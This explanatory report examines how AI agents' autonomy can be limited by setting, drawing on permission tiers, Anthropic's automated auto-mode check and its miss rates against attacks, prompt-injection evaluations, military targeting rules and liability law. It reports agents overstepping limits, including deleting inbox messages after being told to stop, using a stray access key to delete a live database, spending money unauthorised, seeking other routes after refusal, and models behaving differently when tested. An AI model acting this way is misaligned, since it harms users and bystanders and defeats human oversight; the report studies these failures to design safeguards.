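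The framework partly fills this gap by suggesting approval points, which require a human decision before irreversible actions such as making payments, permanently deleting data or sending communications. These would have covered both the deleted databases and the attack on Shambaugh.

Companies have turned these ideas into tiers. Dayos, a software company whose method IMDA describes, scores each type of request to its computer helpdesk by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it:

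| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with audits every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live software or security | Nothing |

The tiers are easy to apply, but the first one looks too generous. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that an agent wrongly granted, but can't take back what somebody has already read or copied, and an audit two weeks later would come too late to prevent that.

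The pharmaceutical company MSD comes closer to a geographic limit. By default, it allows an agent built into an outside supplier's software to act only within that supplier's products. MSD reasons that the supplier has tested the agent there but may not have tested it in other systems. The same argument applies to a weapon whose good record comes only from open country.

Other schemes include little about the setting. IMDA borrows four levels of human involvement from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A human approves every action at the lowest level, significant steps at the next, and only critical ones at the third. At the highest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may check its work later. These levels describe what the human does, so an agent at the highest level could be sorting holiday photographs or replying to patients. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy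 Levels*, likewise grades coding agents by how people delegate the work, from a bounded task to a broader goal. But a bounded task, such as deleting one database, can still be dangerous in the wrong place.

Two binding EU laws include protections that don't depend on a minimum number of affected people, so both can cover a single job applicant. The data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AI Act of 2024 classifies systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and requires human oversight for high-risk ones.

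### When software guards the boundary

Anthropic designed the permission system of its coding agent, Claude Code, to take the operating environment into account. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have instead used an "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews the actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

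The check evaluates both the action and where it would send data. Before the agent uploads code, the check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

Some evidence suggests that the check works better with information about the setting. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, it missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then improved it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but in a set that Apollo kept secret, the improved check also caught about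 half of the attacks it had previously missed.

Under this kind of graded limit, risky actions go to a second program before a human is involved. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much freedom users give agents

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Experienced users appear to watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. That can work well for a user's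 own files, but stopping the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, nearly double the figure from three months earlier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, notes that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

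Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent).

These figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and one of its own models classified the actions. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes. The study did not count how many third parties each action could reach, so it cannot show whether users are more careful when strangers are exposed.

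More recent figures cast doubt on whether user approval is a reliable safeguard. By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of them.

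The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful users normally are. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts that constant requests wear people down, but notes that the automated check still missed 11 per cent and wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

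A limit based on the setting could reduce this fatigue. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and only two would affect anything outside the user's own files, the user would review two requests instead of 200. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session the testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

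The form of the request may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. Users may have more reasons to dislike a plan, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of code. A useful request at the boundary would therefore state plainly who would receive the message or lose the data. Where an error could do serious harm, it is safer still to run the agent without access to the data or tools that could cause that harm, which is the remedy Willison prefers.

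## Which military rules carry over to civilian AI agents?

Armies' main procedures for controlling force have workable equivalents for software agents, but the permission to harm bystanders for military advantage has none. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the US military should treat agents as subordinates, with human commanders who set their goals and limits in advance and answer for the results. Nichols is a US Air Force cyber officer who also runs dozens of agents at home to look for underpriced AI hardware. An army can retrain or punish a soldier who misuses delegated authority, but an agent has no career to lose, so Nichols leaves all the responsibility with the commander.

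Others doubt that one set of rules can suit both fields. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found that people in the United States feared losing human control over life and death in defence, while many saw removing the driver as a benefit in transport. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that command systems need a different design from products built for commercial speed. That is a reason not to copy civilian agents into war, but it is little evidence about whether military rules would suit civilian agents.

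### Five procedures that carry over

**Approval that rises with expected harm.** In the US procedure for air strikes, a high casualty estimate sent the decision to a more senior person. An agent could likewise act alone when little can go wrong, ask its user before a riskier action, and ask someone else before the most dangerous ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts this mathematically. An agent may act alone only if:

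Probability that the action meets every condition for it ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as R rises. As an invented example, an agent might need to be 90 per cent sure before renaming a file and 99.9 per cent sure before emailing customers. The probability is the weak point because it often comes from a model's interpretation of vague instructions, and an agent with an overconfident model would rarely ask for confirmation.

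One engineer in Vorwerck's article already works this way, letting Claude Code run alone on the engineer's own code but checking each review it writes of other people's work. But users are not always the right people to approve an action that benefits them and endangers strangers. A company could, for example, require its data protection officer to approve mass mailings.

**Lists of protected places.** The equivalent of a no-strike list is a list of recipients and systems that an agent may not touch, such as emergency services, courts, hospital equipment and backups. Anthropic describes a similar limit in its coding agent, whose automated check should never approve sending secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

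Such a list works only if software recognises what is on it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a program that sorts an agent's tools by reading their descriptions. Under "never" rules, the program let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Withholding the password to a protected system is more reliable. A civilian list also needs no equivalent of the rule under which a hospital can lose its protection in war, because only the system's owner should be able to let an agent in.

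**Limits on duration, area and number of actions.** An administrator can issue a password that expires after an hour, restrict the agent to a few addresses and cap the messages it may send. A server can enforce all three limits even if the agent malfunctions. But if an agent capped at 100 messages starts ten helpers with the same cap, the helpers can send 1,000 in total. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes credentials whose permissions narrow each time an agent delegates work, so the helpers would have to share the original 100.

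Two cyberattacks suggest that built-in limits can greatly reduce collateral damage. Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. The attackers had different aims, so the safeguards may not explain all of the difference in damage.

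To judge an agent's whole period of operation in advance, its operator can multiply the planned number of actions by the error rate and by the number of people each error would affect. The total can hide one action that could do serious harm, just as an average over ten tank strikes can hide the one beside an apartment building. A plan with 200 harmless edits and one large payment therefore needs a separate decision on the payment.

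Yan asked 35 people to set standing rules for four kinds of action by an AI agent: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was already at work.

**Stopping when the facts change.** An operator needs a way to halt an agent without its cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and carried on when told to stop. Cancelling its password would have worked. Refusing to approve an action may not stop an agent either, because many agents look for another route to the same goal. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that this could be overreach when they had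 objected to the action's purpose and not just the method.

After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS. A company whose agent makes a serious error should similarly pause every copy that could repeat it.

### Consent, care and compensation

The proportionality rule lets a commander accept some expected civilian deaths without the civilians' consent, and the attacker generally owes their families nothing if the attack was lawful. A company, by contrast, cannot defend sending a stranger a false debt notice by pointing to its profit on correct notices. Under civilian law, a court considers whether the person agreed to the risk, whether the company took reasonable care and who should pay for the harm.

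California applies these ordinary rules to AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) restates the existing principle that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The section it added to the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

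Civilian law also tolerates some harm, because it requires reasonable care rather than zero risk. Careful drivers sometimes hit people without being liable. English law, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning anyone their actions closely affect. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and its user may not foresee most of them. Foreseeing harm should become easier as agents' typical errors become well known. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to third parties.

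Strict liability would make a company pay even if it had been careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill by US Representative Lori Trahan that takes this approach, and one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for failing to set reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

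A new EU directive treats software as a product and so extends strict liability to it, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). EU Reporter's *New liability rules for victims to seek compensation for damages* (2024) explains that victims can claim for injury, damaged property and damaged data. A person whom an AI agent falsely accused of a crime would usually need a different claim, such as defamation.

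People also disagree about whether the deployer or the developer should pay. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use the record of an interaction to find where the agent left its authorised task. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao mainly asks whether the sponsorship was part of a shared plan or a step the agent never presented to him. Yao compares an agent that drifts away from its task entirely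 to an employee who abandons work for a private errand. In such cases, Yao also looks to the developer's liability for a defective product.

Schneier's rule seems fairer to outsiders, who can't see an agent's instructions and may not know who developed it. They could claim compensation from the deployer, which could then use the kind of record Yao describes to recover the money from the developer.

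Tort law, a civilian idea, could also help victims of war. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) cites Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons because there may be no individual who intended it.

### Deception and repeated errors

Most civilian agents have no enemy, but some of the people who write to them will try to trick them. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models protected by Anthropic's automated check, while about 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, which OpenAI has since updated. If repeats of the same scenario usually end the same way, the true success rate against the Claude models could still be as high as about 4 per cent.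 Real attackers can also keep changing their methods.

An army can respond to deception by attacking the deceiver, but a shop's AI agent has to keep serving the public, because nearly everyone who writes to it is an ordinary customer. The shop can instead limit what a stranger's message can make the agent do. For example, it might let the agent look up an order but not change a refund address.

People can undo many digital errors, which is an advantage over war. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage to determine which to block, which to allow and which to send to a human. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

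Unlike soldiers, as Nichols observes, copies of one agent can all fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

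Equivalent number = copies ÷ (1 + (copies − 1) × correlation)

Ten copies of the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth about 1.5. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three companies. Some of that correlation would appear even between unrelated forecasters, because the study compares every forecast with the same outcomes.

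A second copy is therefore a poor checker of the first one's work. A model from another company is probably better, and a human may notice errors that both models miss. Companies can also give a new version to a few customers first, so a shared fault does not reach everyone at once.

Tests on an isolated machine can catch many errors, but the error rate may be different in live use. A test may not include strangers who reply in unexpected ways, and developers have found that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The isolation can also fail. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent in a test environment that found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a company's live database. An agent that passes its tests should therefore start live work with few people and few actions.

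### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring people to approve more actions can make them review each one less carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval request had been uninformative. For example, approving a command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

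Yan compared three ways of supervising an agent in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | User approves every action | A model approves routine actions | User sets standing rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
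| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The standing rules did worst because people often chose "ask" and then said yes. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that came back to them, when they should have stopped them. Even the most careful group, which had to review every action, approved 40 per cent. The comparison was not fully random, because some participants joined late and went only into the standing-rules group. No real money or messages were at risk.

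Anthropic's paid testers did much worse, missing more than 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which method to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

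The most promising remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside an isolated environment cut approval requests by 84 per cent. For the requests that remain, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, training them to expect particular errors and removing incentives to approve by default.

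### An illustrative scheme for five settings

The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing standard. It combines the military procedures with consent and reversibility.

| Setting | What the agent may do alone | What needs approval | What is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test machine, after someone has checked the isolation | Anything inside the machine | Any outside connection | Using real passwords or personal data |
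| User's own files | Read and edit files that have a backup | Delete permanently or share a file | Delete the backup |
| Organisation's internal systems | Make small reversible changes and send routine notices to staff | Change many live records or send personal details | Widen its own access |
| Customers, strangers and the public | Draft messages and answer people who chose to contact it | Start a conversation, publish or spend money | Contact people who have refused, or pose as a human |
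| Critical shared systems, such as hospitals and power grids | Read data, raise alarms and take protective steps that the operator approved in advance | Each other change or instruction, by a qualified person | Switch off a safeguard or change every site at once |

Suppose an agent has to send 5,000 messages and gets 0.2 per cent of them wrong. On average, it will wrong ten people, but what happens to them depends on the audience and the message:

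| Setting | Messages | Effect of the ten errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test machine | Payment demands to invented addresses | None | Agent acts alone |
| User's own files | Payment demands saved as drafts | None until someone sends them | Agent acts alone |
| Organisation's internal systems | Meeting reminders to staff | Ten people go to the wrong room | Agent acts alone and sends corrections |
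| Customers | Payment demands | Ten people receive false demands, and some may pay | A manager approves the wording, the list and a first batch |
| Hospital | Changes to medicine doses | Ten patients may take the wrong dose | A clinician approves each message |

The need for approval also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. If the messages to staff gave their new salaries, they would need approval even though they never left the organisation, because ten people might learn what a colleague earns and no correction could make them forget it. A wrong payment demand is easier to put right, since the company can apologise and refund the money.

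Checking every message is slow. In Yan's study, people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, one reviewer would need about 11 hours to check 5,000 messages. If the reviewer caught errors at the same rate as those participants caught unrequested actions, four people would still receive a wrong message. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, about nine would. A clinician who spent a minute on each dose would need 83 hours, and patients who urgently needed the change would have to wait.

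A first batch of 500 messages is quicker to check, but it guards mainly against shared faults. Suppose a fault in the address list garbles every message in one out of 500 mailings. The average is still ten people wronged per mailing, but all 5,000 are wronged in the same mailing. Sending and checking a first batch would limit the harm to 500 people. If the errors were scattered at random instead, the batch would contain only one on average, and 37 per cent of the time it would contain none.

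When errors are scattered, reviewers would do better to concentrate on the riskiest messages. Suppose software flags 250 unusual-looking messages, including eight of the ten with errors. A reviewer who spends a minute on each and catches 90 per cent of the errors among them would finish in just over four hours, and about three people would still be wronged. The company would owe them a correction and compensation for any loss.
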